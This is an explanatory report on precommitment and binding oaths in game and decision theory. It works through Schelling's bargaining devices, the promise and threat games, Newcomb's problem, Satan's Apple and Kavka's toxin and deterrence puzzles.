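# Precommitment, Binding Oaths and Timeless Decision Theory

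## What a binding oath is and what it can change

A commitment is anything an agent does now that settles what it will do later, or that attaches a penalty to changing course. Signing a loan agreement is a commitment, and so is telling all one's friends that one has quit smoking. A precommitment is a commitment made before the situation it applies to arises. A binding oath is a declared commitment that the swearer cannot break, or can break only by incurring a severe penalty. Economists came to the subject through bargaining and military deterrence, and philosophers came to it by asking what it means to choose rationally over time.

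An agent can gain by giving up some of its freedom to act when someone else is also choosing, and bases that choice on what they expect the agent to do. The economist Thomas Schelling made this the centre of his theory of bargaining. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling remarks that textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of a corporation. Few people would lend to a company they could not sue, so the company's exposure to lawsuits allows it to borrow.

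In this report, the swearer is the agent that binds itself, and the rival is the agent whose choice the binding is meant to change. The rival need not be an enemy, and sometimes gains more from the oath than the swearer does. Schelling illustrates the purest case of an oath by imagining a society in which everybody treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer there wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and the seller knows it. The buyer announces that he will pay $16,000 and no more, "cross my heart." The seller must now choose between $16,000 and no sale, so he takes the money. The house is still worth $20,000 to the buyer. The oath changed only his future conduct, which the seller has to take into account.

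### Threats, promises and credibility

A threat commits the swearer to harm the rival in a way that will be against the swearer's own interest when the time comes. A promise also commits the swearer to act against its own interest, but to the rival's benefit. Schelling prefers the word "warning" when the speaker would carry out the act anyway, as when a householder tells a trespasser that he will call the police. If the householder says he will shoot, that is a threat, since he would presumably much rather not.

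Schelling finds promises harder to define. He considers defining a promise as a commitment that the other party can enforce or waive, and he concedes that a single policy often mixes promise and threat. For example, a government that hunts spies without mercy gives them no reason to come forward unless it also promises immunity to those who do.

A threat or promise is credible when the rival has reason to expect the swearer to carry it out. Since the sworn act will be against the swearer's interest, the rival has an obvious reason to doubt that it will happen.

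### The promise game

Two small games show what a credible oath can change. In both, the rival moves first, the swearer sees the move and responds, and each knows the other's payoffs. A payoff is a number that sums up everything a player cares about in an outcome, and higher numbers are better.

The order of moves is essential here, but game theorists have not always paid it much attention. In the 1950s most of them used models that recorded only what each group of players could secure by cooperating, and so left out who could bind himself first. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) credits Schelling with exposing this gap. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to fill it, named Schelling as the first to point out how much depends on the ability to make firm commitments.

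*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) reproduces the promise game from the philosopher Edward McClennen. McClennen labelled the moves with letters, and the names below are only meant to make them easier to follow. Each cell lists the rival's payoff first and the swearer's second.

| | Swearer honours | Swearer exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Rival trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Rival distrusts | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

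We can solve a game like this by working backwards from the last move. If the rival has trusted, the swearer gets 4 by exploiting him and 3 by honouring his trust. If the rival has distrusted, the swearer gets 2 by exploiting and 1 by honouring. So the swearer exploits in either case. The rival can work this out, so he expects 1 from trusting and 2 from distrusting. He distrusts, and each player gets 2, although both would prefer the outcome where the rival trusts and the swearer honours that trust, which gives the rival 4 and the swearer 3.

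This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, but only for the swearer. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had. The rival here doesn't always gain by distrusting. If the swearer will honour his trust, he gets 4 by trusting and 3 by distrusting. McClennen concluded that the swearer has its own disposition to blame, because the rival distrusts only in response to it.

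Now suppose the swearer takes a binding oath to honour, and the rival hears it before he moves. The rival compares 4 for trusting with 3 for distrusting, and he trusts. He gets 4 instead of 2, and the swearer gets 3 instead of 2. The swearer would therefore give up anything less than one unit for the means to swear. In Yudkowsky's example it gives up 0.2, which would leave it with 2.8.

### The threat game

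The second game is an example invented for this report. The swearer owns a treasure that the rival can take or leave alone. If the rival takes it, the swearer can yield and still have something left, or pursue the rival, which would ruin them both.

| Outcome | Rival | Swearer |
|---|---|---|
| Rival leaves the treasure alone | 0 | 10 |
| Rival takes it, swearer yields | 5 | 4 |
| Rival takes it, swearer pursues | −10 | −6 |

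Without an oath, once the rival has taken the treasure, the swearer gets 4 by yielding and −6 by pursuing, so it yields. The rival foresees this and takes the treasure, because he gets 5 by taking it and 0 by leaving it. If the swearer has sworn to pursue any thief and the rival believes the oath, he expects −10 from taking the treasure, so he leaves it. He then gets 0 and the swearer gets 10, which is 6 more than it gets without the oath.

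Keeping the oath lowers the swearer's payoff when a promise works or when a threat fails. Once the rival has trusted the promise, the swearer must settle for 3 when it could have taken 4. A threat that works requires nothing beyond the swearing, because there is no thief to pursue. If the threat fails, the swearer must carry it out and gets −6, when yielding would have brought 4. Schelling points out that the more certain it is that the swearer would carry out the threat, the less likely it is ever to have to.

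The rival's interests also differ between the promise and the threat. He has every reason to help the swearer find a way to make the promise, but he would prefer that nobody had ever invented a way to make the threat.

### Three ways to bind

The simplest way to bind oneself is to remove the option of doing otherwise. In Schelling's example, a driver speeds towards a crossing so fast that he can no longer stop, so the other driver, if he sees this, has to give way. Promises can work the same way, as when two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to wreck it. In the promise game, the swearer would destroy whatever it needs to exploit its rival, and in the threat game it might start a pursuit that nobody can call off.

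Another way is to leave the option in place and attach a penalty to it. In a society without magic words, Schelling's house buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 or else forfeit $5,000. He values the house at $20,000, so he gains $4,000 at a price of $16,000 and less at any higher price, and the $5,000 forfeit turns every higher price into a loss. In the two games, the penalty must likewise exceed what the swearer gains by breaking its oath. That gain is 1 if it breaks its promise after winning the rival's trust, and 10 if it yields instead of pursuing after losing its treasure. If the penalty is too small, the swearer will break the oath anyway, and a rival who knows the figures will ignore the oath.

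The remaining way is for the swearer to change its own disposition, so that it keeps its oath even though every option is still open and breaking it carries no penalty. Yudkowsky imagines people who have evolved, or engineered, a mental ability to stick to diets. Once they make a resolution, they carry it out with no chance of reconsidering. Ordinary people have at best a weak version of this ability. A change of disposition is easy to confuse with a penalty. Someone who keeps his word because he would feel wretched if he broke it faces an internal penalty, and the wretchedness belongs in his payoffs. A pure change of disposition leaves the payoffs in the tables unchanged, and the swearer acts against them.

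Some theorists think a rational agent cannot keep an oath by will alone, and that something outside the will must hold the oath in place, such as a lost option or a fine. Others think a rational agent can keep its word unaided, because it had good reason to give it. Timeless decision theory is Yudkowsky's proposal that an agent should choose as though it were setting the output of the computation that its decision carries out. If a rival can predict its decision accurately, an agent that chooses this way often has no need to swear an oath.

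### Ulysses and the Sirens

In the most famous act of self-binding in literature, Ulysses guards against his own future desires rather than against a rival. He wants to hear the song of the Sirens, which lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast before the ship comes within earshot. He expects the song to change what he wants, and the ropes will stop him from acting on the new desire.

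Elster (2009), in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to a book on self-binding, separates people's reasons for precommitting from the devices they use. Ulysses and the swearer can use the same devices, though their reasons differ. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, describes a traveller who asks for a hotel room without a television, and would even pay extra for it, because he knows he will want to watch the late film. One explanation of such cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* sets out, is that people discount future rewards in a way that can reverse their preferences. They prefer a large late reward to a small early one while both are far off, but prefer the small one once it is close enough. A would-be saver can plan for years to put money aside, yet spend it each time the moment to save comes.

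Both before and after the oath, the swearer in the promise game would rather exploit a trusting rival, for a payoff of 4, than honour his trust, for 3. It binds itself only to influence the rival's move. Yudkowsky concludes that, while Ulysses's commitment only has to bind him, the swearer's must both make it honour the rival's trust and let the rival know that it will. Ulysses could in principle have managed with a private resolution, if he had one strong enough. If the swearer privately resolves to honour but fails to convey this, the rival distrusts it and the swearer gets 1, its worst result in the game. A secret oath is even worse in the threat game, where the rival takes the treasure and the swearer must then pursue him, for a payoff of −6.

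In a footnote, Yudkowsky suggests improving the promise by having the swearer vow to honour only if the rival trusts. If the rival distrusts, the swearer is then free to exploit and gets 2 instead of 1. The rival also has more reason to trust, because distrusting gets him 2 instead of the 3 he would get under an unconditional vow. The threat is already conditional, since the swearer vows to pursue if and only if the rival takes the treasure.

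### Two decision theories and Newcomb's problem

So far, we have assumed that each player picks whatever is best for them. This can be read in two ways, and much of the argument about oaths depends on the difference. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected value when the act itself is treated as evidence about the outcome. Yudkowsky describes this as the act one would be gladdest to learn one had performed.

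The two usually agree. Studying makes a student more likely to pass, and the news that she has studied is also good evidence that she will pass. The two differ when an act is a sign of something good but doesn't help bring it about. The standard example is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. It involves a predictor, an agent that forecasts somebody's choice and acts on the forecast before that person chooses. The chooser faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. If the predictor forecast that the chooser would take only the opaque box, it has put $1,000,000 inside. If it forecast that the chooser would take both, it has left the opaque box empty. The predictor has an excellent record, and it has finished setting up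 the boxes and left before the chooser decides.

| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The evidential answer is to take one box. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, whichever choice people make, those who take one box average $900,000 and those who take both average $101,000. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher average whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

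Causal theorists take both boxes, because no choice made now can change what is in the opaque box. Whether it holds the million or is empty, taking both brings $1,000 more than taking it alone. People who take one box reply that they are the ones who end up rich. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists answer that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality. In a 2020 survey that Wikipedia's *Newcomb's problem* cites, 39.0 per cent of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 31.2 per cent favoured taking one.

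The chooser in Newcomb's problem is in much the same position as the swearer in the promise game. If a full box stands for the rival's trust, taking one box for honouring it and taking both for exploiting it, the chooser and the swearer rank the four outcomes in the same order. The two cases differ in how the other party predicts. McClennen never says that his rival can forecast the swearer's conduct without some visible sign, whereas Newcomb's predictor forecasts people equally well whether or not they have bound themselves.

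If the chooser in Newcomb's problem can bind itself before the predictor makes the forecast, causal theorists can agree with their opponents that it should commit to taking one box, because an irrevocable commitment causes the predictor to put the million in. Some causal theorists also accept that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to take one box in case the problem ever came up, but they still maintain that taking one box is irrational when the time comes to choose.

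## The view that an oath needs something outside the will to hold it

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, starts from the claim that it is easier to convince somebody of a truth than of a falsehood, because there is usually evidence for a truth, such as a doctor's report or audited accounts. So a house buyer who would pay up to $20,000 should look for a way to make it true that he will pay no more than $16,000. The essay, which became chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, is largely a catalogue of such ways. Schelling states the idea behind them as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

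Making up one's mind does not make it true. If the buyer has merely resolved to stop at $16,000 and the seller holds out for $17,000, the buyer can still pay and come away $3,000 better off than with no house, and both of them know this. Schelling grants that the buyer may feel quite sincere, and may not know himself what he would do if the tactic failed. But the resolution leaves the buyer's reasons where they were, and the seller is forecasting from those reasons. (Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, about a prize for merely intending to drink a mild poison, suggests that people may be unable even to form an intention that they expect to have reason to drop.)

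Thomas Hobbes had reached a similar view three centuries earlier. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan* (1651), he discusses covenants in which one party performs first and must then rely on the other, as the rival does in the promise game. Without a government over them, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, since Hobbes thinks the bonds of words are too weak to restrain ambition, avarice and anger. He finds only two things in human nature that could strengthen them: fear of the consequences of breaking one's word, and pride in appearing not to need to break it. He is left with fear, because he considers this kind of pride too rare to count on, particularly among people who pursue wealth, command or pleasure, who make up most of mankind.

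Hobbes defines an oath as a form of speech added to a promise, in which the speaker renounces God's mercy, or asks for God's vengeance, if he breaks the promise. Hobbes holds that the oath adds nothing to the obligation, because a lawful covenant binds just as much without one. The oath does add a penalty, but only for someone who believes in it. Hobbes therefore holds that people can swear only by what they think is God.

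### How large the penalty has to be

An oath holds only if the penalty for breaking it, F, exceeds what the swearer gains by breaking it. That gain is 1 in the promise game once the rival has trusted, and 10 in the threat game after a theft. The threshold for the promise is also 1 if the rival has distrusted, because honouring then brings 1 and exploiting brings 2 − F.

| | Gain from breaking the oath | Penalty needed | Value of a credible oath to the swearer |
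|---|---|---|---|
| Promise game | 4 − 3 = 1 | above 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Threat game | 4 − (−6) = 10 | above 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

A swearer that keeps its oath never incurs the penalty F, however large F is. It does give up something for the device that holds the oath in place, perhaps a lawyer's fee or some useful freedom, even if the rival ignores the oath. The device is worth having only if the swearer gives up less for it than the oath brings in, so the limit is 1 for the promise and 6 for the threat. The threat brings in six times as much as the promise but needs a penalty ten times as large.

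The swearer must also expect to suffer the penalty if it breaks its oath. If it thinks it would escape the penalty half the time, F has to be above 2 to secure the promise and above 20 to secure the threat. Hobbes's oath has this problem with anyone whose faith is weak. Hobbes himself remarks that people commonly fear one another more than they fear God, although God has the greater power.

### Forfeits, reputations, agents and burnt bridges

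Schelling points out a weakness in the simplest of his devices, the house buyer's $5,000 bet. The seller can find the third party who holds the bet and offer him a modest sum to release the buyer. If the third party refuses, the seller will sell the house for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing.

The threat game has the same weakness if players can transfer payoffs like money. Suppose the swearer will owe a third party 12 if it lets a thief go. After a theft, it prefers to pursue and get −6, because yielding would leave it with 4 − 12 = −8. The third party then gets nothing. But if he cancels the debt for 3, the swearer can yield and end up with 1, the third party gets 3, and the thief escapes ruin. All three gain, so a thief who expects this deal will take the treasure. Schelling suggests choosing a third party who is hard to reach, or spreading the bet over so many people that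 nobody could afford to negotiate with them all. He also imagines firms that specialise in holding such contracts and whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

A promise avoids this difficulty if the swearer owes the forfeit to the rival. Exploiting a trusting rival gains the swearer 1 and loses the rival 3, so the swearer cannot compensate the rival for cancelling the forfeit and still come out ahead. In the threat game, a thief who held the forfeit would gladly cancel it for nothing. That is why Schelling treats a promise as a commitment to the other party in the bargain, and insists that a threat must be a commitment to somebody else.

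A reputation staked on an oath is harder to buy back, since no single person holds it. An insurance company can threaten to go to court over a small claim more convincingly than a private motorist can, because its conduct in this case will affect its later ones. A union that deals with many employers can plead that whatever it concedes to one it must concede to all, while an employer with a single plant and a single union has no later negotiations to point to. Reputation binds the swearer only if outsiders learn both what it vowed and what it then did, so a rival can sometimes remove the stake by insisting on private talks. Staking one's reputation on a principle also helps. Schelling doubts that anyone could convincingly commit to a wage of exactly $2.07½, but a union might commit to a cost-of-living formula that produces that figure.

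When the swearer has no later business at stake, Schelling suggests creating some by splitting the matter into parts. Suppose the treasure is split into ten equal lots, each with a tenth of the original payoffs in the threat game. Pursuing the thief of the first lot leaves the swearer with −0.6, which is 1 less than the 0.4 it would get by yielding. If this persuades him to leave the other nine lots alone, the swearer gets 1 for each of them instead of 0.4, a gain of 5.4. It now has a reason to pursue that doesn't depend on any oath. The argument is weaker if both sides know that there are exactly ten lots and that both are rational. The swearer will yield at the tenth lot because there is nothing left to teach, so there is no point in teaching a lesson at the ninth, and so on back to the first. Splitting helps more when the thief is unsure what kind of swearer he faces, or when nobody knows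 how long the series will last. Schelling applies the same method to promises. Two donors who have each agreed to give a million dollars if the other does can pay in small instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment.

The swearer can also hand the decision to an agent. It can give the agent instructions that the swearer cannot change in time, as when American diplomats negotiate under a law that Congress will not reconvene to amend. Or it can choose an agent with different incentives. In the threat game, the swearer might hire a guard who earns his wage only by pursuing thieves and bears none of the resulting loss. The guard then needs no oath, as long as the swearer cannot call him off. Union leaders do something similar when they stir up their members before a wage negotiation. Once the members are ready to throw out any leader who accepts less than $2, the employer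 can see that the leaders are no longer free to accept less.

Burning one's bridges takes the decision away from everyone on the swearer's side, so no penalty is needed to enforce the oath. Schelling's examples include a token force of troops stationed where it could not escape, and a person who visibly carries explosives that will go off if anyone attacks him. He borrows the phrase "last clear chance" from accident law for the last opportunity to prevent a collision. The swearer tries to leave that chance with the rival and make sure the rival knows it.

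The four devices suit threats better than promises, and some promises seem to have no device. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. This is close to the promise game, with the kidnapper as the rival who must decide whether to trust. Both want the prisoner to be able to bind himself to silence, but his word alone is not credible. The prisoner might confess to a crime of his own, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could expose him if he talked. The example strongly supports this view because both parties want the promise to be credible, and wanting this does not make it so.

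### What makes a commitment effective

A commitment has to be irreversible, or at least very hard to reverse. Once a threat has failed, both parties want the swearer to find an excuse for not carrying it out, and the rival can foresee this. Any loophole the rival can see therefore weakens the threat from the start. Schelling recommends tying the threat to acts that everyone can observe, even if those acts do no harm. A rule against carrying weapons leaves less to argue about than a rule against intending to use them. If a government warns that it will punish aggression beyond some vague limit, its opponents can expect it to decide that they haven't quite crossed it. A rival may also release the swearer from a commitment altogether by showing that the swearer has misread it.

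The rival must also see and understand the commitment, because in both games a secret oath leaves the swearer worse off than no oath. It is harder to say what happens when the rival sees the commitment only imperfectly.

Timing matters because the rival can act first. A threat cannot protect a treasure that has already gone, so the best defence against a threat is often to act before anybody makes it. Schelling notes that traffic police carry numbered tickets that they cannot erase. If an officer writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver, the driver has nothing to gain by threatening him. The rival can also bind himself in advance. If two people bargaining by post each sign a final offer before the other's letter arrives, they may be stuck with no sale. Schelling found it remarkable that neither people nor nations have any simple, universal way of making such commitments.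 Most methods are ambiguous, unreliable or only occasionally available.

### Threats that leave something to chance

A swearer whose only punishment is ruinous may want a milder one. In the later chapters of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling shows how the swearer can reduce the punishment by making it uncertain. Suppose a theft in the threat game leads to pursuit with probability *p*, and otherwise the swearer yields. The rival then expects 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* from taking the treasure. If *p* is above one third, this is less than the 0 he gets by leaving it.

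If threats always worked, a milder threat would have no advantage over a harsher one, since the swearer would never have to carry out either. But the rival may fail to understand the threat, or want the treasure more than the swearer supposed, or have already committed himself to taking it. The table shows what happens if, for reasons like these, half of all rivals take the treasure whatever the swearer threatens.

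| What the swearer has arranged | Ordinary rival's expected payoff from taking | Swearer's expected payoff after a theft | Swearer's average if half of rivals steal regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Certain pursuit | −10 | −6 | 2 |
| Pursuit with probability 0.4 | −1 | 0 | 5 |

The certain threat is worse than none, but the uncertain one is still worth making. In general, threatening certain pursuit is worthwhile only if fewer than 37.5 per cent of rivals will defy the threat, whereas threatening pursuit with a probability just above one third is worthwhile until about 64 per cent will. These figures assume that the proportion who defy the threat does not depend on *p*. Schelling concedes that if rivals differ in how much punishment they will risk, a lower probability will deter fewer of them.

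A lottery makes the threat smaller without making the oath easier to keep. If the swearer's die roll calls for pursuit, yielding is still better by 10, so a penalty above 10 is still necessary. Schelling avoids this problem by choosing punishments that nobody fully controls. A man in a rowing boat who says he will drown himself and his companion unless she rows is unlikely to convince her. But if he starts rocking the boat, she has a reason to row, because it may tip over whether or not he wants it to.

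Schelling interpreted limited war between nuclear powers in the same way. Neither side would deliberately choose total war over a small territory, but fighting there raises the chance that panic or misunderstanding will lead them into one. He compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper further down, where one side might slip at any point and pull the other down too, and he rejected the picture of a cliff edge where a statesman decides whether to jump. The risk in such a tactic must be small because the swearer shares it and it begins before the rival has had time to comply. A large risk could destroy them both while the rival is still giving way.

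### Rational irrationality

Everything so far treats the sworn act as a mistake that something has to force on the swearer. Derek Parfit defends this description in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An armed robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children one by one unless he opens the safe. The police are fifteen minutes away. Opening the safe would probably not save the family, because the robber would still have reason to kill the witnesses, but ignoring the threat would be just as dangerous. The man remembers reading Schelling and drinks a drug that makes people briefly but thoroughly irrational. He is soon reeling about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and so would like them killed. Threats and torture can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber can only flee.

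Parfit concludes that any plausible theory of rationality would count drinking the drug as rational, even though what the man does under its influence is irrational. It can thus be rational to cause oneself to act irrationally, but the reasons for doing so do not make the later act rational. Likewise, a swearer can have excellent reason to bind itself to pursue thieves and still have no reason to pursue one. Something outside the will, such as a drug, a rope or a forfeit, therefore has to make the swearer keep the oath.

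An agent that can change its own workings might not need the drug. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) lists money in escrow, public commitments and Ulysses's mast as ways to enforce a later choice, and adds that agents with access to their own motives or decision algorithms could rewire themselves directly. A defender of the outside-support view can accept this. Rewiring, like drinking the drug, is done beforehand and works by changing what the agent will later do. The possibility of rewiring doesn't show that an unmodified agent would have had reason to keep the oath.

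### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, deny that a theory of rationality is at fault if an agent who follows it can lose badly because it cannot bind itself. They support this with a case that involves no rival. The figures below come from Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*.

Satan cuts an apple in half, cuts the remaining half in half, and continues without end. He offers Eve the pieces one at a time, faster and faster, so that she has considered them all within two minutes. She values each piece at its size, so the first is worth 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, a loss she values at 10. There is no penalty for taking any finite number.

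Suppose Eve is sure that her choice about one piece won't influence her choices about the rest. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she will lose Eden whether or not she takes the first piece. If she is going to take only finitely many others, taking the first piece as well won't make her lose Eden. Either way, taking the first piece leaves her better off by 1/2. The same reasoning applies to the second piece, for a gain of 1/4, and to every later one. So she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing everything.

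Eve would do much better if she could bind herself. If she swore to take only the first ten pieces, she would have 1,023/1,024 of the apple and keep Eden. No number is the best one to swear to, since one more piece always adds a little, but any finite number leaves her far better off than −9. A plan she remains free to drop does not help, because when Satan offers the eleventh piece, it is worth 1/2,048 to her, and taking that one piece will not make her lose Eden. An oath that only makes further eating very unlikely does not help either. If she still has one chance in ten million of taking each later piece, independently of the others, then with probability 1 she will take infinitely many.

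Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is rationally required to take every piece. To make this more plausible, they replace her with an endless series of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others recommend, and whatever they recommend, Eve is better off with piece 37, so neither he nor any other adviser has made a mistake. Arntzenius and colleagues also deny that Eve's sequence of choices is irrational as a whole. They argue that people decide one thing at a time, and that a rule about whole sequences would give Eve no motive to refuse any particular piece. On their account, people like Eve are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind."

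The swearer in the promise game is in a similar position to Eve, since it gets 2 where a bound agent would get 3. Eve's own later choices ruin her, while the swearer loses because the rival can foresee what it will do. The promise game involves one choice and no infinities, so anyone who finds the infinite apple too strange to learn from can still ask the same question about it. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a later study of Eve's case, compares her to people with circular preferences, whom a trader can drain of money by selling them one exchange after another. Circular preferences are a standard example of irrationality, yet Eve's preferences have no obvious defect.

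### The Binding Principle and Meacham's objections

Meacham turns the defence of Eve into a general rule, the Binding Principle. Under this rule, a decision theory's counterintuitive results do not count against it if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues never put it in quite those words, but one of them confirmed to Meacham that he had understood their position correctly.

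Meacham first shows that the Principle has awkward consequences for the causal decision theorists who proposed it. They have long had to explain why followers of evidential decision theory end up richer in Newcomb's problem. One of their answers is that evidential theorists end up poorer in other cases, such as one devised by Arntzenius. The Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90 per cent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether he will win it. A winning bet pays more on the Red Sox and a losing bet loses less, so the evidential theorist always backs the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. The causal theorist ignores the predictor, always backs the Yankees, and can expect to win $7.

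An evidential theorist who can bind herself will swear beforehand to back the Yankees, and will do as well as the causal theorist. Under the Binding Principle, her losses without an oath therefore do not count against her theory. Binding does not always help a causal theorist in this way in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor made its forecast before the chooser was born. No oath the chooser takes can affect what is in the opaque box, and by causal reasoning an oath to take one box would only forfeit $1,000. Even a causal theorist with a perfect power to bind herself therefore takes both boxes and can expect to leave with $1,000, so the Principle does not excuse her low winnings.

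This shows a limit on outside devices. Every device in Schelling's catalogue works by causing the rival to expect something, so none can affect a rival who settled his expectations before the swearer existed. That does not prove the Principle false, and causal theorists can still give their usual reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality.

Meacham's argument against the Principle itself starts from another puzzle, by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Death has arranged to meet a man tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and chose the city using a very reliable forecast of where the man will go. Once the man leans towards one city, he has evidence that Death will be there, so causal decision theory favours the other. Some causal theorists reply that this problem disappears if he can toss a coin and abide by the result. He then has an even chance of survival, provided that Death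 cannot predict the coin.

Meacham finds the reply irrelevant. In the original puzzle the man has two options and almost no hope, and a man with an unpredictable coin faces a different and much easier problem. The coin would help him, as would knowing everything, but nobody thinks a theory's bad advice to ignorant people stops mattering because omniscient people would not need it. He thinks the Binding Principle rests on the same mistake. An Eve who can swear to stop after ten pieces has options that the original Eve lacked, so her success does not defend the theory that led the original Eve to disaster.

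Meacham does accept a weaker principle, that a theory is not to blame for a loss that no rule could avoid without binding. But Eve could have avoided her loss by following a rule Meacham constructs, on which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do. She would then keep her place in Eden without any oath. His objection seems right as far as it goes, since the fact that an agent would prosper with an extra power is little evidence about whether it reasons well without it. The objection is weaker against Schelling, whose advice is for agents who will break an unsupported oath, whether or not a better theory would have them keep it.

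Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts Meacham's comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. He has argued elsewhere that ideally rational agents need a capacity to randomise, and he is "somewhat sympathetic" to the idea that they also need a capacity to bind themselves. He attributes this idea to Arntzenius and colleagues, though they claimed only that rational people should welcome the power to bind themselves and that lacking it is no defect of reason. On Schwarz's view, an ideal agent that knows the predictor is about to make a forecast would bind itself to take one box. When the time came, it would carry out the plan like an automaton, without deciding to take one box. The support for the oath could therefore be part of the agent and still lie outside anything the agent decides at the time.

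One might go further and bind oneself now to take one box in any future Newcomb problem. Schwarz doubts that this would leave one better off. He imagines a demon who offers the same two boxes but fills the opaque one only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes from this demon, so people who had bound themselves to take one box in the original problem get $1,000 and everyone else gets $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no way to tell which disposition is better without knowing which predictor one is likelier to meet. A reader of his post replied that people who reward trustworthiness are much more common than vengeful demons, which seems a fair point about ordinary life. Schwarz answered that ordinary people also care about their integrity and reputation, so their payoffs are not just the sums of money that the puzzle assumes.

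## The view that a rational agent can keep an oath unaided

In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Chrisoula Andreou observes that a commitment can look either redundant or irrational. The swearer doesn't need an oath if it will prefer honouring anyway, and if it will prefer exploiting, keeping the oath means choosing what it likes less. Schelling's answer is to add a fine or remove an option so that the swearer prefers honouring. Several philosophers think this is often unnecessary, because an agent that had good reason to give its word can have good reason to keep it. They first have to explain how such an agent could sincerely intend to do something it knows it will prefer not to do.

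### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines an eccentric billionaire who sets a vial of toxin in front of a woman. Drinking it would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will reach her account by ten tomorrow morning, and she will then be free to change her mind.

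She would accept a day's illness for a million dollars, but the billionaire is paying her only to intend to drink the toxin. By tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking won't change that. She considers intending tonight to drink the toxin and changing her mind tomorrow, but someone who plans to change her mind does not intend to drink. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and repeats to herself that she will drink it.

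Kavka doubts that this will work. He thinks an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting. If it were an order that people gave themselves, she could simply give the order at midnight. But she has every reason to intend to drink and no reason to drink, and only a reason to drink could support the intention. He compares this with belief, where evidence keeps people from believing whatever they like.

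The billionaire's contract also rules out Schelling's devices. The woman's son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests that she sign an agreement to give all her money to the political party she likes least if she fails to drink. Her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract forbids such outside incentives and hypnosis, so the woman can rely only on her own will.

The swearer in the promise game faces the same difficulty if the rival can tell what it really intends. The rival's trust corresponds to the million dollars, since it comes before the act and depends only on what the rival expects. The swearer would gladly honour that trust in exchange for getting it, because it would end up with 3 instead of 2. Once it has the trust, though, honouring it only lowers the swearer's payoff by 1. A swearer that foresees this apparently cannot intend to keep the oath, even though it can say the words.

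### Kavka's paradox of deterrence

Kavka (1978) had already found this difficulty in nuclear deterrence. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate. It fears that leaks or spies would expose a bluff. But if the attack came, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because doing so would kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. Kavka admits that such situations may be rare, since defenders can usually bluff.

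Kavka argues that it can be right to form the intention to retaliate even though it would be wrong to carry it out. Moralists have generally assumed that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong, and Kavka finds this assumption in Abelard, Aquinas and Kant, among others. The assumption is plausible for ordinary intentions, which affect the world mainly through the acts they lead to. But the intention to retaliate also affects what the enemy does, and if it deters the enemy, there is never an occasion to retaliate. The nation can want to have the intention without wanting to retaliate.

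Kavka then argues that a rational and morally good agent cannot form the intention at all. An agent that doesn't accept conclusive moral reasons as conclusive is not good. One that does, but is still disposed to retaliate, is acting against its own view of the reasons and so is not rational. A vengeful agent that wanted to punish the attackers whatever the harm to others could form the intention. Kavka concludes that a good person might have a duty to corrupt himself, perhaps through re-education that changed his values. Deterrence theorists had already suggested handing the decision to a vengeful agent or an automatic machine, and Kavka adds that the defender could hand it to his own altered future self.

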